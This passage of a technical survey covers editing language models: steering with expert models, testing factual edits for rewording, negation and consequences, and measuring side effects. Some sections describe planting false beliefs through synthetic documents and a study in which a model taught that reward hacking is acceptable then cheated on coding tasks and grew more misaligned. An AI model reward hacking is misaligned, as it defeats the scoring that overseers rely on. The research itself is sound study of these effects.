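Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 as the next word and a neutral word 0.4. The expert gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the anti-expert 0.8 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, each base probability is multiplied by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, which gives scores of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. After rescaling to add up to 1, the insult has a probability of about 9% and the neutral word 91%. Where the expert and the anti-expert agree, the ratio is 1 and the base model's score is unchanged. OnceEdit instead averages its models' probabilities with a learned weight.

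Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 52.0% of prompts with the base model and 12.8% with DExperts. DExperts also raised the perplexity of the output, measured with a larger model, from 25.5 to 32.4. Further training of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic text raised perplexity by a similar amount but reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only to 36.0%. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful anti-expert.

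The same experts reduced the toxic share for a small version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%, although OpenAI's API gave the system only the 100 most probable tokens. Experts trained on film reviews also worked on web text, where they raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%. On prompts that had always led to negative continuations, that share rose only to 36%, so a strongly worded prompt can still outweigh the experts.

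In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the test on GPT-2 Small. With DExperts, toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements without slurs, 1.5% of continuations were still toxic, which they interpret as a loss of robustness. But they give no ToxiGen figure for GPT-2 without DExperts, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped there. Their classifier may also miss implicit hate.

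Each continuation took 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold slowdown may come from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose further to 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the prompts. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 new tokens there instead of 20.

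### How the families compare

All four families have changed a tendency in at least one test, but no published study appears to have run all four on the same model and prompts. The existing comparisons cover two or three families, and their rankings differ.

On GPT-2 Large, subtracting a task vector reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did. On the SafeEdit benchmark, gradient editors did better than the weight editor Ext-Sub, even though they used one case at a time and Ext-Sub trained on the whole data set. Ext-Sub, which subtracts only the unwanted part of a toxic model, reached 58.9% safe replies to new prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 62.5% for MEND and 74.0% for FT-L. Wang and colleagues left out SERAC because it needs a smaller model from the same series, which Mistral-7B lacked.

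The main results for task vectors and DExperts on GPT-2 Large use different prompts, classifiers and measures. Ilharco and colleagues also ran a test closer to that of Liu and colleagues, using the same prompt collection, classifier and measure (the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt). Toxicity fell in this test too, with little change in perplexity. But they drew their prompts from the whole collection and from its hardest part, whereas Liu and colleagues used only harmless ones. The main results can be roughly converted to a common measure by assuming that every continuation is equally likely to be toxic. The rate per continuation $r$ then satisfies $1 - (1-r)^{25} = 0.52$ for the base model, which gives 2.9%. The same calculation gives 0.55% for DExperts, a reduction by a factor of about five, close to the factor of six for the task vector. The assumption is crude,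 since some prompts are much riskier than others, but the comparison suggests that neither method is clearly stronger.

For sycophancy, there is even less to compare. The studies use different models and measures, and some test only a choice between given answers.

The kind of tendency may matter more than these scores when choosing a method. A harmful request is usually recognisable from the prompt, so a gated editor such as ToxEdit can leave other prompts alone. Toxic text can follow an innocent prompt, and sycophancy can affect any question in which the user expresses a view, so a gate that reads only the prompt has much less evidence of either. In these cases, a task vector takes less compute for someone with access to the weights, because it adds no computation to each answer, and its scale is easy to adjust. Expert and anti-expert models suit a base model whose weights are unavailable,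 provided that its API returns token probabilities.

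## Testing whether an edit has worked

An edit to a fact should be easier to test than an edit to a tendency. After the Darrieux edit, a tester can ask the model for her mother tongue and check that it answers "English". But a model can pass this test and still fail when someone rephrases the question. The sequence of tests below starts with the edited prompt and ends with an argument.

| Test | Prompt | Passing answer |
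|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | English |
| Rewording | "Which language did Danielle Darrieux grow up speaking?" | English |
| Free generation | "Please answer the question: What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" | English, with nothing false or meaningless after it |
| Negation | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" | Any language except English |
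| True or false | "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English", then the same with "French" | True, then false |
| Consequence | "Does Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue descend from Latin?" | No |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? I read that it was French." | Still English |

The base model should get the same prompts as the edited model. Otherwise a weakness the base model already had, such as ignoring the word "not", can look like a fault in the edit.

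### QAEdit and realistic questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues measured how far the usual tests overstate success. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions and their true answers, taken from three public collections, one of them made up of real Google searches. A typical question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so every edit was a real correction. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

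With six editors and three models, average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual test and 38.9% under realistic questioning. Harder questions explain little of this, because the averages also fell on the older test sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The main cause was the way of testing, which differed in four respects:

- **The prompt.** The usual test repeats the edited prompt exactly. The realistic one puts an instruction before the question and "A:" after it.
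- **Teacher forcing.** The usual test relies on it, whereas the realistic one uses free generation, so one wrong word can lead to others.
- **The length.** The usual test looks at only as many tokens as the reference answer has. In the realistic test, the model has to end its answer itself.
- **Partial credit.** The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so "University of Chicago" gets most of the marks when the right answer is "University of Michigan". In the realistic test, another language model judges the whole answer right or wrong.

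Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows reliability in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| With an instruction in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
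| Without partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| With the model ending its own answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For every editor except GRACE, the last step lowered scores the most. The drop was even larger without the instruction, with FT-M falling from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it many times or added something false. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The reference answer for Darrieux is a single word, so "English English English" would get full marks on a test that cuts the output to that length.

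A right answer followed by nonsense is a less serious fault than a wrong answer, and software that cuts the text at the first line break would hide some of the nonsense. FT-M's loss covers only the words of the answer, so the edit doesn't train the model to stop after them. Adding an end-of-text marker to the training answer could fix this.

The exact size of each step is uncertain. ROME scored 69.1% under realistic conditions on all 10,467 QAEdit questions that Llama-3-8B had got wrong, but 13 points lower on a random sample of 3,000, which is a larger gap than random sampling should produce.

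### How the families ranked

The table gives reliability on QAEdit under realistic questioning, in percent. MEND was incompatible with Llama-3-8B.

| Family | Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | ROME | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| Weight | MEMIT | 55.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Gradient | FT-M | 61.1 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Gradient | MEND | 33.3 | 54.4 | – |
| Memory-based | WISE | 21.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
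| Memory-based | GRACE | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The gradient and weight editors averaged 56% and the two memory-based editors 7%, so the overall average of 38.9% describes none of these editors well. ROME had the highest mean over the three models, but FT-M did best on rewordings, with 55% against 50% for MEMIT and 47% for ROME.

GRACE scored 99.8% in the usual test but near zero with the added instruction. Adding "A:" after the question changes the prompt's last token. GRACE takes its key from that token, so the gate probably stays shut. Without the added instruction, GRACE answered 99.2% of questions correctly when the tester cut the text to the reference length, and 30.1% when the model had to stop by itself. Its failure therefore comes largely from the change of template. Anyone using GRACE should make the edits with exactly the template that the finished product will use.

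Oddly, GRACE did better on rewordings (8% to 10%) than on the edited questions. This could be because its gate stayed shut, leaving the unedited model to answer. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model could not answer, but it could still answer some rewordings of them.

The ranking does not cover ensembles, SERAC or retrieval into the prompt, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They accept that editors which put the fact in the prompt may do better on such questions. The ranking also holds only for single edits, because after 1,000 edits in sequence all the editors except FT-M were nearly unusable.

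### Negation

A model that outputs "English" whenever Darrieux's name comes up would pass every test so far. Liu and colleagues tested nine weight editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, for this fault in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and then added "not" to the prompts. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer.

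| Test set | Prompt ending in "is" | Prompt ending in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The other eight editors showed much the same pattern, as one would expect from methods that attach the new value to the subject's name.

The low figure for WikiCounterfact, another set of false statements, is partly due to the scoring, which counts only exact matches with the new answer. When Liu and colleagues instead counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, the figure after "is not" rose from 6.2% to 80.3%. MEMIT's edits had therefore shifted the model towards the new answer on this set too, although the model seldom wrote that answer out.

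They also reversed the experiment by making edits such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asking what her mother tongue is. On CounterFact, the model edited with MEMIT gave the denied answer 81.5% of the time. A correction worded as a denial can therefore teach the model the claim it denies, so an edit request should always state the right answer.

Liu and colleagues give no results for the unedited models, which weakens the negation test. A model that knows Darrieux was French might well continue "is not" with "English, but French", so some of the 69.4% may have been there before the edit.

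### True-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues also turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original prompts but accepted only 37.3% of the statements as true. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better, at 98.2% and 64.6%. Acceptance also varied by test set, ranging from 13.6% on WikiCounterfact to 48.8% on zsRE for Qwen edited with MEMIT.

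The scoring rule makes these figures somewhat too low. It leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but counts as failures those that the model called true before and false after. This is unlikely to explain a fall from 93.4% to 37.3%.

Weight editing seems to leave many models able to produce an answer that they then reject. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the opposite pattern. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and each model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce it. The two studies used different models and facts, but the contrast supports Liu and colleagues' view that weight edits often link a word to a name without teaching the model the fact.

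When Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a new answer to a factual question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed both answers as true. The training text did not include any statement that the old answer no longer held, so adding such statements might help.

A true-or-false test needs to include both the old statement and the new one. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After a weight edit, the model may reject the statement "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English". After fine-tuning, it may accept both that statement and the one with "French". Testing both statements would also reveal a model that answers "true" to everything.

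Liu and colleagues tested only weight editors, so their results are not evidence against fine-tuning, ensembles, memory-based editors or hypernetworks such as MEND.

### Consequences in MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Two test sets from 2023 made it standard to test an edit's consequences. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, contains questions that depend on a chain of up to four facts. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model edited to name Keir Starmer as the British prime minister should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

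*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the kinds of question in Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits with an edit to the name of the musician Prince's sibling. For Darrieux, they would be:

- What language family does her mother tongue belong to? (Germanic)
- What is the mother tongue of the actress who played the title role in *The Earrings of Madame de…*? (English, because Darrieux played it)
- What is the mother tongue of Danielle Yvonne Marie Antoinette Darrieux? (English, because this is her full name)
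- In which city was she born? (Bordeaux, as before)

Both test sets count an answer as correct if the expected words appear anywhere in the model's text, so a model can pass by accident. In one of Pohl and colleagues' examples, the model had to say where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian parliament, then mentioned that he was born in Rome, and this was counted as correct.

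The choice of score can change whether editing appears to help. Pohl and colleagues tested four editors on RippleEdits, making 16 simultaneous edits to GPT-J. By this word search, the unedited model scored 54.3% and all four editors scored lower. When the researchers instead checked whether the model predicted each token of the expected answer, the unedited model scored 35.3% and the editors scored between 50.2% and 62.6%. RippleEdits contains many questions whose answers should not change, so an unedited model can do quite well on it.

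In more recent tests, weight editors still failed on many consequences of an edit. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five of them on GPT-J with RippleEdits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also 64.7% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept. AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but also more of the unwanted ones (71.2% against 65.9%).

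These success rates are far higher than the roughly 17% Singh found for both ROME and AlphaEdit on the same model and test set. A gap that large must come mainly from how the two studies chose and scored their questions.

Evaluators must choose how to count edits that fail outright. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* follows RippleEdits in testing an edit's consequences only if the edit passed a first check. Suppose editor A succeeds with 20 of 100 edits and gets the consequence right for 10 of them, while editor B succeeds with 90 and gets it right for 40. A then scores 50% and B 44%, although B produced four times as many right answers. It is fairer to count a failed edit as a failure in every later test.

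Huang and colleagues suggest checking some consequences of an edit before changing any weights. Their editor, JNO, searches for new values for the edited fact and its consequences together. It rejects the edit if those values don't make the right answers likely enough. This could prevent bad edits, but tests also need to count the rejections, because otherwise the editor could improve its score by attempting only easy edits.

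A tester should also check whether the base model could answer the question if given the new fact. If it can't identify English as a Germanic language, the Latin question doesn't test the edit. The simplest control is to put "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" in the base model's prompt and ask the same question. A fair target for the edited model is to do as well as the base model does with that sentence in its prompt.

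### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

Someone who really believed that Darrieux grew up speaking English would rely on it when writing her biography and defend it in an argument. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this belief depth. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as an invented development in recent news, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

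One of the planted facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply it, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

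They compared three ways of planting a fact:

1. **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) for each fact, and they used the most effective one.
2. **Weight editing.** They split the account of each fact into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
3. **Fine-tuning on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. They fine-tuned Llama on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

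AlphaEdit did poorly in nearly all the tests. Prompting worked well when the model only had to use the fact, but the model often dropped the fact when challenged. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents, the model used most of the facts and kept to them when challenged, though it dropped some of the absurd ones. More reasoning made little difference in a test on Qwen3-32B, which rarely reversed its position partway through.

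Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate true from false statements using the model's internal vectors. The probes classified most facts planted by prompts or documents as true. A stricter probe, trained on planted facts themselves, could pick out most of the false ones, but it could not distinguish the most plausible facts planted with documents from real knowledge.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each of these facts came with several paragraphs of background. If a claim contained too little context, the model could not connect it with the others, and if it contained too much, the key became noisy. AlphaEdit may not do as badly with a simple fact such as Darrieux's mother tongue. But when Liu and colleagues used it to edit such facts from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still accepted only 76.5% of the statements.

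Training on synthetic documents is an expensive form of gradient editing. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. For plausible facts, 2,000 to 10,000 documents were often enough. Variety mattered more than realism. Paraphrases of a single text worked almost as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere.

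For Darrieux, the documents might be interviews, film reviews and obituaries, all based on one written account of her life. That account would also include where she was born and how she came to speak English, so it would settle whether the model should answer London or France, which a one-sentence edit leaves open.

An alternative that takes less compute is to train one model to believe any claim in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a special tag before its document, then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model treated 86% of the new facts as its own knowledge after training on 10,000 facts, up from 9% before training. On questions about the facts' implications, it did nearly as well as models fine-tuned separately on each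 fact, but it abandoned the facts more easily under pressure.

One score, designed to test how models behave when they believe something false, counts an answer as a failure if the model mentions that the fact came from the prompt. That rule suits the test, but for an ordinary correction, naming the source is harmless and may even be welcome.

Passing all these tests does not guarantee that a belief will affect what the model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach Llama-3.3-70B that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is acceptable behaviour. The model expressed this view, applied it and defended it. The researchers then trained the model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. If it had really seen cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. But it became more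 misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Stating the same view in the prompt during training prevented this problem.

In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions did steer the later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. They studied an attitude, and the results may differ for a fact about an actress. Still, anyone who trains a model further after an edit should repeat the tests.

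### Whether small edits are still worth making

Someone with five facts to correct could argue that this matters little to them, because they need only five edits that work and can test each one and discard the failures. Yang and colleagues still defend weight changes as worth pursuing. Under their realistic conditions, ROME edits made one at a time to Llama-3-8B worked for 69.1% of questions that the model had previously got wrong. Liu and colleagues tested models only after 2,000 edits, so it is unknown how much of the failure on negation and true-or-false questions would appear after one.

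The reply is sound for a few facts that people ask about directly. It is much weaker when the model has to reason with the new fact, because there are too many consequences to test one by one. It also depends on running the tests, since about three in ten of those ROME edits failed and the usual test would have missed nearly all the failures.

A reasonable minimum standard for calling an edit successful is that the model, using the finished product's own prompt template and ending its answers itself, does all of the following:

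- gives the new answer to the edited question and to at least five rewordings, one of them after some unrelated text;
- does not give the new answer when the question is negated, unless the base model makes the same kind of error with facts it knows;
- accepts the new statement and rejects the old one;
- answers questions about consequences as well as the base model does with the fact in its prompt;
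- keeps to the new answer after one unsupported objection.

A group of edits should be scored by the share that pass every test, because separate averages for each test can look much better. If 90% of edits pass each of the five tests and the failures are independent, only 59% pass them all. An edit that gives the right answer to direct questions but fails the other tests may still be useful, for example in a product that asks only one fixed question. It should then be described as a change to the answer to that question, and the prompt should also include the fact wherever the model has to reason with it.

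## Measuring side effects on unrelated behaviour

An edited model can pass every test about Danielle Darrieux and still have changed in other ways. It may now call Montesquieu an English speaker, make more mistakes in arithmetic or answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Testers can't check every other prompt, so they have to sample. It makes sense to start with prompts closely related to the edit, where damage is most likely, and then move to less related ones.

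| Group of prompts | Example after the Darrieux edit | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | The new answer spreading to similar subjects | Changes in any other area |
| Other prompts with the same answer | "The official language of the Bahamas is" | Damage to the use of the words "English" and "French" | Damage to other words |
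| Random text | Any sentence from an encyclopedia | Small shifts in many places | Serious damage in one small area |
| General skills | School mathematics, common sense | Loss of ability | Changes in facts, style or values |
| Safety and character | A harmful request, a moral question | Changes in conduct | Rare failures, and topics the tester didn't think of |

Locality is about how much the edited model differs from the base model, but most published scores compare the edited model's answers with an answer key.

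### Locality scores that rely on an answer key

Wei Liu, Haomei Xu and colleagues criticise these scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026). In one of their examples, an edit moves Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A colleague called Mike should still work in Illinois. Researchers check this in three ways:

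- exact accuracy, which requires the model to give the reference answer word for word;
- token accuracy, the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing;
- the comparison score, which requires only that Mike's old workplace be more probable than the edit's new one. CounterFact's neighbourhood score works this way.

The reference answer often differs from the unedited model's answer. Wei Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model judge the replies. Only about 33% agreed with the reference answer, compared with 51% on CounterFact. For the other questions, a high score cannot mean that the edit preserved the reference answer, because the unedited model did not give it.

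Exact accuracy is also far too strict, because a chat model can phrase a right answer in many ways. On the zsRE questions where Llama's answer agreed with the key, the wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time.

Token accuracy hardly depends on the model's knowledge. It was 40.6% on questions where Llama's answer matched the key and 37.6% where it didn't. Teacher forcing explains much of this, because once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to predict whatever the question was.

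The comparison score is too lenient because it compares only two answers. It would not fall if the edited model began to give a third answer, such as that Montesquieu spoke Latin. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama scored 81.2% on the questions where its answer differed from the answer key.

These faults matter when someone tunes an editor. Weakening MEMIT's preservation penalty lowered the comparison score on CounterFact only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but it lowered agreement with the base model on the most likely next token from 95.4% to 74.1%.

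On zsRE, the usual score, token accuracy, rose from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% after 2,000 edits with the standard penalty, even though the most likely next word had changed on 56% of the prompts. This may be partly because every zsRE edit pushes the model to answer a question with a bare name, and answering unrelated questions the same way would match the answer key more often. If so, some of the 56% reflects a change in style rather than knowledge.

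### KL divergence and the top word

The alternative is to compare the two models' predictions directly. If the base model gives each possible next word $w$ a probability $P(w)$ and the edited model gives it $Q(w)$, then

$$
\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} .
$$

Suppose the base model completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French" at 0.7, "English" at 0.2 and some third word at 0.1. After the Darrieux edit, the figures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is

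$$
0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.236 - 0.139 + 0 = 0.097 \text{ nats},
$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. "French" is still the most likely word, so a test of the top word finds no change, and neither does the comparison score. But if the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, the model now calls Montesquieu an English speaker twice as often as before.

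The top word can also change when the probabilities barely move. If the probabilities of "French" and "English" go from 0.46 and 0.44 to 0.44 and 0.46, the top word changes, but the divergence is only 0.0009 nats. The two words were nearly tied before the edit and still are. Reporting both measures avoids either mistake.

KL divergence has no natural scale, so Wei Liu and colleagues also measure top-*k* overlap, the share of the base model's *k* most likely words that are also among the edited model's *k* most likely. For example, if the models share four of their five most likely words, the overlap is 80%. With *k* = 1, the measure shows whether the models agree on the most likely word.

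An average over prompts can hide large shifts on a few of them. A mean divergence of 0.4 could come from a shift of about 0.4 on every prompt, or from a shift of 4 on one prompt in ten and none on the rest. In the second case, the model would be unusable for some topics, so the prompts with the largest divergence are worth reading.

### How MEMIT, AlphaEdit, WISE and RLEdit rank

Wei Liu and colleagues tested ten editors, each with 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. The table gives four of them.

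| Editor | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: comparison score | CounterFact: same top word | CounterFact: KL | zsRE: same top word | zsRE: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 0.09 | 53.1% | 1.75 |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.43 | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 0.63 | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 5.62 | 1.7% | 3.51 |

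In the direct comparison, AlphaEdit, which protects other facts with an approximate projection, disturbed more predictions than MEMIT, although the two look equally safe on the usual score. AlphaEdit's KL divergence was also higher on both test sets for GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sometimes by a very small amount.

WISE ranks first for locality on CounterFact largely because it barely edited the model. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality, so a locality score means little without a reliability score. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this in 2022 by combining reliability, generalisation and the neighbourhood score in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. On that measure, the unedited Llama would score about 13, WISE 20 and MEMIT 88.

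On zsRE, the two new measures rank WISE and MEMIT differently. WISE kept the top word more often, but its divergence was three times as high. Its overlap was nearly the same for the top one, five and ten words (53% to 58%). This suggests that WISE's gate left over half of the prompts unaffected and sent the rest through a matrix that changed the predictions almost completely.

RLEdit changed nearly every prediction. It may do better on a long series of small batches, which it was designed for, but this result is a reason not to use it for one large batch.

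The new measures also rank editors more consistently. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between rankings on CounterFact and zsRE averaged 0.82 for the new measures and 0.10 for the usual ones. This is good evidence that the usual scores are mostly noise at this level of detail. It doesn't prove that the new measures capture what users care about, because a measure can be consistently wrong. The rankings also vary between models. On GPT-2 XL with zsRE, WISE kept the top word on only 0.8% of prompts.

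Wei Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures use only the prediction for the first word after the prompt, so the measures miss changes later in an answer and count a harmless change to its opening as a difference. They also acknowledge judging the measures partly by how closely they follow the strength of MEMIT's penalty, which is only a rough guide to an edit's actual side effects.

### Neighbours in a conversation about the edited subject

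Neighbourhood prompts normally appear on their own, but in a real conversation the user may already have mentioned the edited subject. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which tests this case by placing the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

They made one edit at a time and measured how often GPT-J preferred the true answer for the neighbour:

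| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The added sentence misleads the unedited model as well, which accounts for about 20 points of each fall. ROME and MEMIT lost twice that much. KL divergence grew about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but by only 60% for FT-L. (The absolute values are in the millionths, so they are not comparable with the 2026 figures above.)

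The paper calls these side effects "loud facts". In one example, ROME edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. One likely reason is that the edit puts a strong signal for the new answer at the subject's name, and the attention step then carries that signal to later words unrelated to the subject.

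The ranking reversed on CounterFact+, with FT-L ahead of both weight editors. FT-L is a poor editor in other respects, so this is no reason to choose it. The test takes little extra compute, since it adds only one sentence to each prompt, and it reveals a fault that does not show up with isolated prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test longer dialogues.

### Other prompts that need the same words

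An edit can also make a model worse at predicting a word wherever it occurs. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from reproducing passages of their training text. Their editor, OVE, changes the vectors that individual neurons add to the model's running total, so that the next word of the passage becomes less likely. If OVE stopped a model from continuing the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* with "single man", it might also make "single" less likely in "not a single one".

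Their protocol has three levels, and it is a good model for other kinds of edit:

1. Same-word controls are unrelated sentences in which the right next word is one that the edit targeted. Hakimi and colleagues count only sentences that the base model completed correctly, and measure how many the edited model gets wrong.
2. Random contexts show how far the whole distribution moves, as measured by KL divergence.
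3. Broad tests cover the probability of encyclopedia text and accuracy on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC-Challenge (school science) and questions about facts from Wikidata.

One experiment applied 634 edits to OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, and restored the original weights after each one. With up to five vector changes per edit, OVE broke 19.3% of the same-word controls, while every benchmark score changed by less than 0.4 points. With up to 20 changes, it broke 53.3% of the controls and the benchmark scores changed by less than 0.6 points, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage in either case.

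This damage is worse than the percentages alone indicate. From the sentences sampled for each word, Hakimi and colleagues kept those that the base model had predicted most confidently, so the edits broke many predictions that had been fairly confident.

The broad tests are still necessary. On Llama-2-7B, a rival editor called REVS broke 12.4% of the controls and lowered the benchmark scores by 4 to 9 points. OVE with five changes broke 4.3% of the controls and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. On OLMo-7B, however, OVE did more same-word damage than REVS, so a locality result for one model is weak evidence about another.

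For the Darrieux edit, the same-word controls would be sentences unrelated to her where "English" or "French" is the right next word. The edit might make the model avoid "French" in all of them, or produce "English" where "French" belongs. CounterFact's neighbours cover a small part of this, but they all use the same relation as the edit.

### General skills and the number of questions

Many benchmarks don't detect the damage that editing does. Pohl and colleagues ran six sets of general language tasks on edited versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and on most sets the edited models scored about the same as the base model. Scores differed between editing methods only on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are old, weak models that probably do little better than guessing on some of the other tasks, so editing can't lower their scores there by much.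 A benchmark is useful when the base model does well on it but not perfectly.

The two sensitive tests revealed damage that the editing tests had missed. After 16 edits made by fine-tuning GPT-J with a LoRA adapter, the model predicted 75.6% of the answer tokens in zsRE correctly, close to the best score of 76.4%. But when this method made more than one edit at once, the model's perplexity on LAMBADA rose into the millions. Pohl and colleagues had tuned the adapter's settings only for success on the edits.

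Even a sensitive benchmark needs enough questions. Suppose the base model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the edit, it gets 40 of those 700 wrong and 20 of the other 300 right, so accuracy drops from 70% to 68%. Would another 1,000 questions of the same kind also show a drop?

The standard error measures how much the drop would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. Both models answered the same questions, so only the 60 changed answers matter. If $b$ answers turn wrong and $c$ turn right out of $n$, the standard error of the drop is

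$$
\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{60 - 0.4}}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0077,
$$

or about 0.8 points. The drop is 2.6 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, which asks how often 60 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20, gives a probability of about 1.3%.

Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as independent samples. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is then

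$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.020,
$$

or 2 points. The same drop now looks like noise. Keeping the answer to each question therefore makes the test much more sensitive at no extra cost.

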